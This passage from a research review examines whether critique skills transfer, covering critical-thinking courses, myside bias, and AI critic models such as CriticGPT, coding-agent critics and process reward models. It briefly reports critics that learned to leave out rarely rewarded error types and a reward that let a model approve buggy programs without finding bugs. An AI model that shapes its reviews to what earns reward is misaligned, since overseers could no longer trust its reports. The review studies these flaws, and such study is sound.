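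### What the positions predict

McPeck doubted that any experiment could settle his dispute with Ennis, because they disagreed about what critical thinking is and so about what would count as evidence of it. That is a fair objection to a single test of "critical thinking", but it has less force against a narrower question, such as whether a critic trained on proofs becomes better at finding particular faults in a memo. The two philosophers were writing about students, but their positions imply different answers to that question.

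Suppose the memo has three faults. Its argument is circular, it relies on a survey of people who attended a police open day, and it compares assault figures from before and after the police changed how they record them.

McPeck's position implies that training on proofs would help little with any of the three problems, and that training on material about policing and crime statistics would help much more. Siegel's implies that the critic should get better at finding the circular argument, because proofs must not be circular either. The critic may still miss the biased survey, because proofs give no practice in checking samples, even though that is a fairly general skill. Hardly anyone in the debate would expect training on proofs to help the critic notice the change in recording.

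Ennis's distinction between ability and disposition also predicts that transfer may depend on prompting. If the critic finds the circular argument only when asked to check for one, it has transferred the ability to find circular arguments but not the disposition to look for them.

Moore's position implies that the critic could fail in a different way, by treating the memo as a bad proof and objecting to every claim that is merely probable. Davies's 2006 position suggests avoiding this by training the critic on general principles in several fields, so that it also learns how each field uses them. His later position implies that a critic with strong general reasoning should need only the relevant facts. Developers could test this by giving the critic those facts, including the date of the change in recording, and checking whether it then judges the memo as a criminologist would. If it still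 objects to claims because they are merely probable, it was missing the field's standards as well as the facts, as Moore would expect.

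## What critical-thinking courses achieve

Critical-thinking courses are the closest human equivalent to training a critic, since students practise finding faults in arguments and then look for faults in new ones. A successful course could raise scores on a general test of critical thinking, help students find errors in a subject it never covered, or make them more critical of their own beliefs. Most studies measure only test scores, but people often take higher scores as proof of the other two benefits.

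### What the standard tests ask

The oldest standard test, the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, covers inference, assumptions, deduction, interpretation and the evaluation of arguments. In the inference section, people read a short passage, accept it as true, and rate several conclusions on a scale from "true" to "false", with "insufficient data" in the middle. A passage in the same style might read: "In March, a town library started opening on Sundays. In April, it lent 20% more books than in the previous April."

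| Conclusion | Expected answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The library lent more books this April than last April | True | It follows from the figures |
| Sunday opening caused the increase | Insufficient data | Something else may have changed, such as the number of schools nearby |
| The library lent no books on Sundays in April | Probably false | Libraries usually lend books when they are open |

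The conclusion about Sunday opening contains the same kind of mistake as the essay that blamed police officers for crime. But test-takers see the conclusion on its own line and know they have to judge it. The official reading a memo has to notice which of its fifty claims needs checking, and may have to look up the facts that would expose the mistake.

If a course spends ten weeks on short passages like those in the Watson-Glaser critical-thinking test and then gives students that test, a higher score would be near transfer. The topics will be new, but the task, format and prompts will be the ones students practised. The psychologist Daniel Willingham complains that researchers usually evaluate such programmes this way. If students practised argument and debate, the final test tends to measure whether they can evaluate arguments or debate both sides of a question.

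### Average gains on general tests

Philip Abrami and colleagues carried out the two best-known meta-analyses of critical-thinking instruction. The first, in 2008, covered 117 studies with 20,698 participants. Its 161 effects averaged 0.34 standard deviations, but 60 of them came from studies with no comparison group. For the second, in 2015, the team collected 867 effects and kept the 341 that came from standardised tests in studies with a comparison group. These averaged 0.30 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

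The comparison groups mostly had ordinary lessons in the same subject, so novelty and an enthusiastic teacher could explain part of the gain. Abrami and colleagues also checked for publication bias less strictly than Sala and colleagues did for working-memory training. They calculated that 1,833 missing studies with no effect would be needed to lower the average effect to 0.10, but this assumes that the published effects are accurate. Their plot comparing small and large studies did look roughly symmetrical, which is some reassurance.

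Both meta-analyses compared four types of course that Ennis had distinguished. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) gives the 2015 averages:

| Type | What students are taught | Effects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Principles of critical thinking, with no particular subject | 44 | 0.26 |
| Infusion | A subject, with the principles pointed out along the way | 152 | 0.29 |
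| Immersion | A subject, in a thought-provoking way, without stating the principles | 61 | 0.23 |
| Mixed | A subject, plus separate lessons on the principles | 84 | 0.38 |

In 2008, mixed courses did clearly best and immersion clearly worst, which suggested that teachers needed to state the principles. Later, with more and better studies, the order was nearly the same, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. General courses did about as well as infusion, which McPeck would not have expected. However, the tests were also general, so general courses had the advantage of resembling them.

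Gains were larger on tests of critical thinking within the subject of the course, such as questions about biology experiments after a biology course. They averaged 0.57, or 0.40 when Abrami and colleagues counted only standardised tests. The comparison is rough because the studies used different tests, but it fits the usual pattern of smaller gains on tests that are less like the training.

Longer courses did no better than shorter ones. The average effect was 0.66 for courses of up to two days and 0.23 for those of more than a semester, although there were only 13 very short courses and the differences were not significant. Short courses may have scored higher because their students take the test while the lesson is fresh, as Fong and colleagues' participants did.

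The most successful courses combined discussion, realistic problems and individual coaching, in which an expert corrects a student's errors. Their average effect size was 0.57, compared with 0.32 for courses with only discussion and realistic problems. This looks promising for critique training, where it is easy to give feedback on particular errors if somebody has marked them. But only 19 effects came from courses with all three elements, and coaching showed no clear advantage when the team analysed it separately.

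### Do extra courses add to what college teaches?

Students may learn to evaluate arguments through their ordinary studies. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (Huber and Kuncel, 2016) pools 71 reports from a 48-year period and estimates that four years of college move a student from the 50th percentile to the 72nd, a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations.

College may not cause all of the improvement. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) points out that most such studies have no comparison group of people who stayed out of college, and people may reason better as they get older. Many students also finish with weak skills. According to Conversable Economist's *Higher Education and Critical Thinking* (2022), an international study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, placed 58% of entering students and 47% of finishing students in the two lowest levels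 of its test. That modest difference could be partly due to weaker students dropping out.

Huber and Kuncel also found that colleges that added general critical-thinking instruction to the curriculum did not produce larger long-term gains. Nursing programmes are expected to teach critical thinking, but their students gained no more than others. The American Educational Research Association's *Study Snapshot* (2015) quotes Huber's warning that spending time on critical thinking takes time away from reading, writing, mathematics and technical skills.

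This result and Abrami and colleagues' average of 0.30 could both be right if a dedicated course teaches students early what their classmates pick up over the next few years. The benefit would then appear in a test at the end of the semester but not in one at graduation. The difference may also arise because a course designed and run by researchers works better than a policy that hundreds of lecturers have to carry out.

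### Drawing maps of arguments

An argument map is a tree diagram with the conclusion at the top and the reasons and objections below it. Students must also add any premise the author left unstated. In a map of the essay on policing, the conclusion would be "hiring officers raises crime", and the stated reason would be "cities with more officers record more crime". To connect them, the student must add something like "nothing else explains the correlation", which is the weak point of the argument.

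Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied a 12-week seminar at Princeton University in which 105 first-year students mapped arguments from philosophy papers. The students spent more than five hours a week on exercises and received detailed feedback. The comparison group was 56 other first-years. The researchers tried to recruit people who had wanted to join the seminar but could not get a place, which reduces self-selection bias but does not remove it.

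Both groups took the logical reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, before and after the seminar. In this section, students read short arguments on many subjects and answer questions such as which fact would most weaken an argument. The seminar students improved by an average of 2.6 questions and the others by 0.5. Cullen and colleagues report an effect size of 0.71, which they calculated by dividing the 2.1-question difference by the standard deviation of the gains, about 3 questions. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, about 4 questions, gives 0.5. The seminar students also started slightly lower, so they had more room to improve. After adjustment for starting scores, their advantage was 1.5 questions, an effect size of a little under 0.4.

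This is still a substantial gain, on a test that the teachers did not write. It shows that practice on philosophy can help people analyse arguments about other subjects, at least when the whole argument fits in a paragraph and can be judged without outside knowledge. The study can't separate the effect of the maps from the effects of the feedback and the hours of practice, because the comparison group had no training in analysing arguments.

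A grader who did not know who had written which essay also rated the seminar students' essays higher than those of students in an ordinary philosophy course (an effect size of 0.87). But there were only 15 seminar essays, and no earlier essays to compare them with. The topics were also philosophical, so this was near transfer.

In other studies of argument mapping, students took both the LSAT section and the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, and the effects were about three times larger on the California test. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the test itself explains the difference, partly because its two versions share identical or nearly identical questions. If they are right, some of the gains in the wider literature come from students seeing the same questions twice.

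### Finding errors in an unfamiliar subject

Willingham accepts that some principles of good thinking hold in every field, but argues that people need knowledge to use them. Willingham's *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (*American Educator*, 2020) gives the example of the rule that a control group should match the experimental group in everything except the treatment. No two groups match in everything, so the researcher has to know which differences matter. These might include age and prior knowledge in a study of learning, or poverty and how the police record crime in a study of policing.

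Reading critically also depends on knowing the subject. Willingham writes that advice to "look for hidden assumptions" is little help with an opinion piece about the war in Afghanistan if the reader knows very little about the war. Expertise in a neighbouring field is only a partial substitute. Technical writers, for example, do not make good newspaper writers, according to Willingham.

Willingham concludes that nobody has a proven way to teach general thinking skills directly. He recommends teaching specific skills, such as judging a historical document by its author and purpose, along with the knowledge each skill requires, and having students practise them for three to five years. Comparing examples can speed up this learning. In one experiment, business students compared two stories, one about a shipping problem and one about a spring-break trip, in which the same kind of contract settled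 a dispute. Two weeks later, they were more likely to use that kind of contract in a new negotiation than students who had read the stories without comparing them.

André Tricot and John Sweller went further in 2014, saying they could not find any general thinking strategy that had passed a randomised controlled trial that changed one factor at a time and measured far transfer. They argued that experts do better because they remember many problems and solutions from their own field. In their view, people do have general strategies but acquire them without being taught.

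*No Evidence of Transfer of Learning Between Problem-Solving Tasks* gives some support to doubts about transfer. Practice on one set of puzzles did not help people with another set that looked identical but had different rules. The researchers think learned patterns explain this better than a general method of searching for solutions does, though they don't rule out a role for search.

Tricot and Sweller set a standard that hardly any course could meet, because a course changes the teacher, the materials and the amount of practice at once. The lack of a perfect trial is a reason for doubt, but it does not show that general strategies fail. Fong and colleagues' randomised experiment on sample size nearly meets the standard. Tricot and Sweller could answer, as McPeck might have, that the lesson taught statistical knowledge, and that the test came with a hint.

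Few studies test the same students both inside and outside the subject they were taught. Schoute and Alexander (2025) reviewed 45 studies of undergraduates published since 2010 and singled out two that did. In one, Dawit Tiruneh and colleagues redesigned a physics course on electricity and magnetism to encourage critical thinking. Their students did better than a comparison class on critical-thinking questions about physics but not on a general test. In the other, political science students answered probing questions as they read and improved more on the test in their own subject.

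An earlier experiment was more encouraging. Anat Zohar and colleagues taught nearly 500 Israeli seventh-graders to recognise fallacies, isolate variables and find hidden assumptions as part of their biology lessons. The pupils did better than a control group on both a general test and a biology test. However, the researchers wrote both tests, so the general questions were more likely to call for the skills the lessons had covered.

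Most of the other studies that Schoute and Alexander reviewed cannot settle the question. Only four assigned students at random, and more than half relied entirely on students' self-reports. About 80% of these measures showed a benefit, compared with 65% of the tests in which students demonstrated the skill. In *Situating Higher-Order, Critical, and Critical-Analytic Thinking*, Loyens, van Meerten and colleagues (2023) also found positive results for courses built around problems and projects, but warned that many of the studies they reviewed had no control group.

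Teaching a specific check may be more reliable than teaching critical thinking as a whole. Across 64 controlled experiments, training people to judge whether a source is credible had an average effect of 0.42. The most effective method was lateral reading, in which people leave a web page to find out what others say about it. Lateral reading is a general procedure, but it works by giving readers knowledge they lack. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a moderate harm (−0.33) to a very large benefit (1.17).

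Some researchers read this literature more favourably. *An Evaluative Review of Barriers to Critical Thinking* cites the meta-analyses as evidence that explicit teaching works and that the skill is general enough to teach in any discipline, though it notes that transfer has been a problem. Abrami and colleagues concede that standard tests measure a narrow set of skills, but think those skills may be a first step towards more ambitious kinds of criticism. Supporters can also cite Heather Butler's 2012 finding that people with higher scores on a critical-thinking test reported fewer bad consequences of their own decisions, such as large credit card debts. This suggests the tests measure something useful, but it doesn't show that a course would improve anyone's decisions, because careful people may both score well and avoid debt.

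Critical-thinking instruction raises scores in many subjects and age groups, by more than working-memory training raises scores on reasoning tests. The evidence does not establish that those scores measure how well students would review a memo on policing. Edward Glaser, who co-wrote the Watson-Glaser test, made a similar distinction in 1941, concluding from his own teaching experiment that the attitude of wanting evidence for beliefs transferred most widely, while skill in applying the methods of reasoning was limited by knowledge of the subject.

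### Criticising one's own beliefs

Someone who can find errors in other people's work may still overlook their own. Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence by whether it suits one's view. For example, an official who campaigned for more police might search for flaws in a study that finds no benefit from extra police but accept a weaker study that finds one.

In a 1979 study, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. The researchers swapped the studies' methods for half the students, so that neither conclusion always came with the better method. Students on both sides rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and found fault with the other. They knew how to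 criticise research, but they applied stricter standards to results they disliked.

Reasoning ability seems to do little to prevent bias toward one's own side. Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2008) told some American students about a German car that was unusually likely to kill people in other vehicles, and asked whether the United States should ban it. About 78% said yes. When the car was an American Ford and the question was whether Germany should ban it, only about 51% said yes. Students with high scores on the university admission test were as biased as those with lower scores.

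Dan Kahan and colleagues reported something worse, that skill with numbers could make the bias larger. They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The rash got worse for 25% of the people who used the cream and only 16% of those who did not. Many people miss this because they see that 223 users improved and decide that the cream works. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice it. Other participants saw the same figures presented as crime rates in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. They did better when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among those who were weaker with numbers and 45 among those who were stronger. The skilled participants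 seemed to check the figures carefully only when the obvious answer was unwelcome.

That result may not hold up. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. Together, the studies give little reason to think that people who reason better are less biased, and it remains uncertain whether they are more biased.

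Education might reduce myside bias. In 2003 Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich asked students to give arguments on both sides of questions such as whether people should be allowed to sell their organs. Those who had spent longer at university showed less myside bias, even after the researchers allowed for age and ability. But less biased students may be more likely to stay at university. A student's bias on one question also did not predict their bias on another, which makes it doubtful that there is a general tendency a course could reduce.

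Studies of courses rarely measure myside bias directly. The nearest equivalent in Abrami and colleagues' data is a set of 25 effect sizes for dispositions such as open-mindedness, which average 0.23. Researchers usually measure dispositions with questionnaires, and students who have just spent a semester being told to be open-minded know which answers are expected.

Asking people directly for opposing arguments may work better. David Perkins and colleagues found in 1991 that people with higher IQs gave more arguments for their own side of an issue but no more for the other side. When an interviewer pressed for opposing arguments, people gave many more. They had the ability to criticise their own position but had not used it, which fits Ennis's distinction between ability and disposition. A developer could test a model for the same gap by comparing the faults it finds in its own memo with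 those it finds when the same memo is attributed to someone else. The developer could run each version with and without a request for the best case against the memo.

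## Critics trained on computer code, applied to other tasks

In June 2024 OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to find bugs in computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) wrote in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that they wanted a method for long, open-ended tasks that have no answer key. They started with code because people can more easily establish whether a reported bug is real. They also tried the critic on answers mostly unrelated to code, which made their paper an early test of far transfer in a critic.

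### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

People rate ChatGPT's answers as part of its training, and a rater who overlooks a bug rewards the model for writing it. OpenAI wanted a critic that would point out such bugs to the raters. The training had four main steps:

1. Contractors edited subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
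2. The same contractors compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on their own description of the bug. They rated each critique on whether it caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, or contained nitpicks or invented problems, and on its overall quality.
3. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the critic until it wrote critiques that the reward model scored highly.

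The full version of CriticGPT added a search that produced 28 candidate critiques of each answer and chose one by combining the reward model's score with a bonus for each passage criticized. A larger bonus led to longer critiques, which identified more bugs but also contained more false alarms.

In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass the check. In the same review, it criticized the function for only being able to read files, although the task had not mentioned writing to them.

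Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of code to those of human contractors in 63% of cases when the bugs had occurred naturally. CriticGPT also caught far more of the inserted bugs, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. But it raised many more nitpicks and false alarms than the contractors did.

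### The test on "flawless" answers

OpenAI tested CriticGPT outside code on a large set of ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called "flawless". A version of CriticGPT without the search wrote one critique of each answer. Whenever the critique reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers that first raters had called flawless.

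It is tempting to read this as a fourfold improvement, but the two percentages measure different things. The 6% is a share of all the answers in the check, while the 24% is a share of the answers that the critic had flagged. McAleese and colleagues do not say how many it flagged, and that number matters a great deal. For 1,000 answers, the possibilities include:

| Answers the critic flags | Faults that reviewers confirm (24% of those flagged) | Faults that second raters find without critiques (6% of all answers) |
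|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 60 |
| 250 | 60 | 60 |
| 500 | 120 | 60 |

If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, it led reviewers to only as many faults as second raters would have found without it. It would still have saved work, since reviewers would have read 250 answers instead of 1,000.

Seeing the critique may also have changed the reviewers' judgment, either by showing them a real fault they would otherwise have missed or by leading them to give an unfairly low rating. McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs might mislead people into mistakes they would not have made alone.

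The most serious gap is that nobody tested a model without critique training on the same answers. ChatGPT caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did, with only a prompt asking for a critique. On bugs that people had found in ChatGPT's code, CriticGPT without the search could be less thorough than ChatGPT, partly because it had become more cautious about objecting. ChatGPT might therefore have found as many faults as CriticGPT did in the answers rated flawless.

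The test shows that CriticGPT could be useful outside code, but even a clear win over ChatGPT would not have shown how much training on code contributed. The reward model was also trained on people's ratings of ordinary ChatGPT answers, so CriticGPT could have learned from it what people dislike in essays and advice. Some of the flawless answers involved code, so part of the 24% may come from the subject CriticGPT was trained on.

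### What the critic learned to leave out

McAleese and colleagues also compared critics' performance on inserted bugs and naturally occurring ones. The version of CriticGPT without the search did better relative to ChatGPT on the inserted bugs than on the natural ones. The researchers explain that it had learned to omit many types of error that contractors had rarely inserted. The ratings probably encouraged this, because raters could count any additional objection as a nitpick or a false alarm.

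Practice at spotting some things may have made others easier to miss, as in Kline's letter-crossing experiment. For the official with the crime memo, this would be worse than a simple lack of transfer. Contractors who put bugs into Python code have no reason to insert a biased survey or a confusion of cause and effect, and training on their bugs could make a critic less likely to mention such faults than it was before. The test on flawless answers could not have detected this, because reviewers looked only at answers the critic had objected to.

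The method also depended on knowing where at least one bug was. Raters mostly agreed about whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug but often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. They disagreed most on ordinary, low-rated code for which they had no description of a bug. When OpenAI trained critics only on unaltered code, they did much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a poor reward model.

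A developer could also plant faults in policy memos, for example by deleting the sentence that says the police changed how they record assaults. Raters could then agree on whether a critique identified the omission. They would still have to judge the critic's other objections without a known answer to check against, and the critic would mainly learn about faults that somebody had thought to plant.

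### Errors that appear only when the program runs

CriticGPT's training did not even help with every kind of code. In another experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of CriticGPT did not significantly improve their choices.

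McAleese and colleagues suspect the comparison was uneven. ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a correct solution to such hard problems, while the critic had only one attempt to find the error in each solution. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) offers another explanation. In its experiments, written critiques raised a model's score on competition mathematics by 63 percentage points but lowered scores on competition programming by 28 to 64 points. A reader can see a wrong sign in a line of algebra, but may not notice that a program fails on an empty list without running it on one.

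A critic can still learn to spot some of these errors by reading. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic on 18,820 programming problems without human ratings. One model wrote a program, the critic commented on it, and the first model revised it. The critic earned a reward if the revised program passed its tests. In the final evaluation, the critic wrote its critiques without seeing any test results.

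On hard competition problems, the first model solved 7.9% by itself, 8.4% after a critique from the untrained critic, and 11.8% after one from the trained critic. The trained critic's feedback turned 0.85% of solutions from correct to incorrect, compared with 1.82% for the untrained critic's. Unlike the CriticGPT test, this one compared the trained critic with an untrained one, and it shows that training helped, though the problems were in the subject the critic was trained on.

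The benefit was less reliable when the critic advised GPT-4o, a stronger model. GPT-4o again solved more of the competition problems with the trained critic than with the untrained one (23.0% against 20.2%), but it solved fewer of a second set of recent programming problems (33.4% against 35.4%). Both sets test the same skill in the same way, so this was near transfer by any definition.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Its successor can open the rest of the project and run programs, which helped it catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms. Special training for code review improved it further. A critic of policy memos could use lateral reading to find out how the police recorded assaults, but it could not test a policy the way a code reviewer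 can test a program by running it.

### From Python to nine other languages

Some newer critics comment on an agent's work while it is still in progress. A coding agent is a model that works on a software project by itself, opening files, running commands and editing code until it marks the task as finished. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to comment every few steps. The critics learned by imitating critiques that a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, had written about agents working on Python projects.

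The researchers then tested one of these critics with two agents, on Python projects and on projects in nine other programming languages. These are the percentages of reported software problems that the agents fixed:

| Agent and projects | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, Python | 20.0 | 20.6 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, Python | 8.8 | 10.0 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Next, other languages | 9.7 | not reported | 11.7 |
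| Qwen3-32B, other languages | 1.3 | not reported | 3.3 |

On Python, most of the gain came from the training. On the other languages, the trained critic added two points for both agents, or six more fixes out of 300. The paper's introduction gives a larger gain, 2.6 to 3.6 points on seven languages. Either figure suggests some transfer, but without an untrained critic for comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain the training caused.

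Gandhi and colleagues also examined what the training had changed. Before training, the critic followed the required format in 43% of its critiques, invented commands in 19%, and gave almost the same advice every time, which was to run a test. After training, it followed the format in 86% and invented no commands. Both improvements are useful in any programming language, so part of the transfer may have little to do with understanding code.

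The trained critic also learned to recognise bad working habits. In one case, an agent kept using an editing command that added another copy of the same code each time. The critic flagged the repetition and directed the agent to use a different method. An agent can repeat a failed step like this in any programming language, and it could do the same while gathering evidence for a policy memo. A critic with this skill might interrupt an agent that repeats a useless search, but still miss the biased survey in the finished memo.

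### From automatic tests to real projects

When only the programming language changes, tests still decide whether the agent succeeded. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, changed how success was checked in coding tasks. They trained critics on benchmark attempts that tests had marked as successes or failures. These critics produced scores without written explanations.

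The researchers then applied the critics to coding agents' work for real users. Such work has no definitive test, so they used two rough signs of success: whether the project accepted the change and how much of the agent's code survived in the final version. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a critic scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for a critic that guesses.

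The critics trained on benchmarks scored 0.48 for accepted changes and 0.45 for surviving code, no better than guessing. The best critics that had also trained on real projects scored 0.64 and 0.69. The subject, programming tools and type of agent were much the same, so the failure seems to support the idea that a difference in how work is checked can matter as much as a difference in subject.

However, the benchmark critics had not learned their original task very well. Their AUC on new benchmark problems was 0.59. When picking the best of eight attempts at a problem, they chose a successful one 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. As with some of Dinsmore and colleagues' students, the problem may have been the original learning rather than the transfer. Some of the critics trained on real data also did poorly, scoring only 0.51 to 0.58.

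Better evidence comes from the researchers' analysis of 24 features of the agents' behaviour and their users' reactions. On benchmarks, agents that tested too little or left the work incomplete succeeded 15 to 21 percentage points less often. In real projects, the same faults were linked less strongly and less consistently to success. The measures of success were noisier there, which would weaken any link, but users also change their minds, fix small problems themselves and care about things that no test covers. Learning which faults make tests fail may therefore not teach a critic which faults matter to users.

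### Solving problems and criticising answers

Learning to criticise code may make a model better at solving problems in another field, at criticising other people's solutions there, or at both. Papers about trained critics sometimes present better problem solving as evidence of better criticism.

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, trained a small model on programming problems. The model wrote a program for 80% of the problems, and for the other 20% it judged whether a given program was correct. It received a reward when its verdict matched the test results. The researchers trained a second model on the same problems but had it only write programs. The second model works like an active control group, because both models had similar amounts of practice on the same material.

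They then gave the models four kinds of logic puzzle, including some in which the solver has to combine clues to work out which facts belong together. These are the average scores:

| Model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 46.7 |
| Trained only to write programs | 48.8 |
| Trained to write and judge programs | 52.8 |

Training models to judge programs as well as write them raised their scores four points above those from training on writing alone. This is good evidence that practice at critique can improve reasoning in another formal domain. Ruan and colleagues conclude that both reasoning and critique abilities transfer, but the models only had to solve the puzzles, not find errors in faulty solutions.

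In the one direct test of the model's judgment, Ruan and colleagues had it write ten programs for each problem in a coding benchmark, judge each program 64 times, and submit the one it most often called correct. This did not improve its results. They suggest that the model could not judge a finished program well without the reasoning that had produced it. If so, the critique training improved how the model thought while writing but did not make it a reliable reviewer of its own finished programs.

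The reward may have contributed to the problem. It depended only on the verdict, so the model could earn it without locating or explaining a bug. To allow for tests that ran too slowly, the researchers also counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. Some of the programs the model learned to approve must therefore have contained real bugs.

Skill at solving tasks can also transfer between domains without any critique training. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes a model that, after training on office tasks, completed 77 software tasks it had previously failed. Using criticism well is a separate skill. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), models trained to respond to a teacher's comments on mathematics became better at using comments on code, although their first attempts at the code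 did not improve. If revised drafts get better, a developer therefore has to find out whether the critic has become better at finding faults or the writer has become better at responding to criticism.

Xie and colleagues also tested their critic outside code. It had to pick the correct answer from pairs of answers to questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. It was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and was competitive with stronger models that had no such training. But the average includes programming questions, on which the critic did particularly well, and the model it was built from could presumably judge answers to many of the other questions before the training. The result is compatible with some transfer across subjects, but only to questions with known answers.

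### Code reviewers reading prose

Developers of newer code critics still tend to evaluate them on code. *ExecuCritic* (2026), for instance, trains a critic together with the model whose programs it reviews and reports better results on programming and software repair. The closest thing to a test on ordinary writing comes from commercial review tools for software projects.

Many projects now contain instruction files, which give coding agents plain-language directions, such as where to put new code. These files can be well written but factually wrong. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared AI code reviewers' comments on these files with the problems human reviewers had found. Two of the more thorough products, OpenCode and Claude, caught 3.9% and 3.2% of those problems. In one case, an AI reviewer praised a file for the point it got wrong.

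Lack of effort is part of the explanation. About a third of the reviews by another product, Codex, were brief dismissals that did not discuss the instructions. This looks more like a missing disposition, in Ennis's sense, than a missing ability, although the products that did discuss the instructions hardly did better.

The reviewers also miss most problems in code. In *OpenCodeReview* (2026), the systems tested found between 5% and 29% of the known problems in software changes, and those that found the most had the lowest accuracy, with only 7% to 8% of their comments matching a known problem. The two studies used different material, so the gap between 4% and 29% only roughly indicates how much harder the instruction files were. The products' weak results on prose are a reason for caution about using them on a memo, but they do not measure whether training on code helps or hurts, because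 the products run on general models that have learned from far more than code.

Prose can be easier to review than code. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) gave models backtests to review, both as code and as written descriptions. A backtest applies a trading strategy to past prices to see how much money it would have made, and a rigged one might use prices that a trader could not have known at the time. With an open-ended prompt, the main model tested caught 81% of the flawed backtests in prose and 73% in code. It also wrongly flagged 38% of the sound ones in prose and 94% in code.

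A different prompt, written with sound submissions in mind, removed the false alarms in both versions, and the model still caught every flawed backtest in code. This kind of prompt did not work for every model. GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, still objected to 38 of 48 sound backtests. For the better models, the wording of the prompt affected how readily they objected more than the change from code to prose did.

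## Error detectors trained on mathematics and planning, applied to other subjects

Code critics such as CriticGPT write comments, which people have to judge one by one. Many critics trained on mathematics produce only numerical scores, so researchers can run them on thousands of solutions in any subject and count the results. Researchers have tested the most common type of these critics, the process reward model, on law, medicine and history as well as mathematics.

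### From step scores to a chosen answer

A process reward model takes a question and a solution divided into steps. It gives each step a score between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the step is correct and follows from the previous steps. A low score detects and locates an error but does not explain it.

Researchers often score a whole solution by its lowest step score, because one wrong step can ruin a calculation. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 therefore gets 0.2 rather than the average of 0.67.

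These scores can help choose between solutions. In plain majority voting, a model answers the same question many times and the most common final answer wins. In weighted majority voting, each solution counts for its score instead of one full vote:

W(*a*) = sum of min(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₖ) over all solutions whose final answer is *a*

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the step scores of one solution, and the answer with the largest W wins. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question five times:

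| Solution | Final answer | Step scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | A | 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | A | 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 | B | 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7 |

A wins the plain vote by three votes to two. In the weighted vote, A gets 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 and B gets 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, so B wins.

A detector that gave every solution the same score would not change the result of the plain vote, so the gain over plain voting measures what the detector contributes. The measure is indirect, because spotting an error affects it only if doing so changes the winning answer, and no detector can help if all the solutions are wrong.

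### Gains in mathematics, law and history

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, measured this gain on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They used about 150 questions per subject, and a small general model wrote 16 solutions to each. The detectors they tested included Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, which its developers had trained on PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions in which people had labelled each step as good, neutral or bad. The table's last column shows results for VersaPRM, a detector that Zeng and colleagues trained on all 14 subjects.

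| Subject | Plain voting (% correct) | Gain from mathematics-trained detector (points) | Gain from VersaPRM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | 4.80 | 6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53 | 2.94 | 6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | 2.00 | 7.46 |
| Law | 35.93 | 0.35 | 7.93 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | 0.34 | 4.30 |
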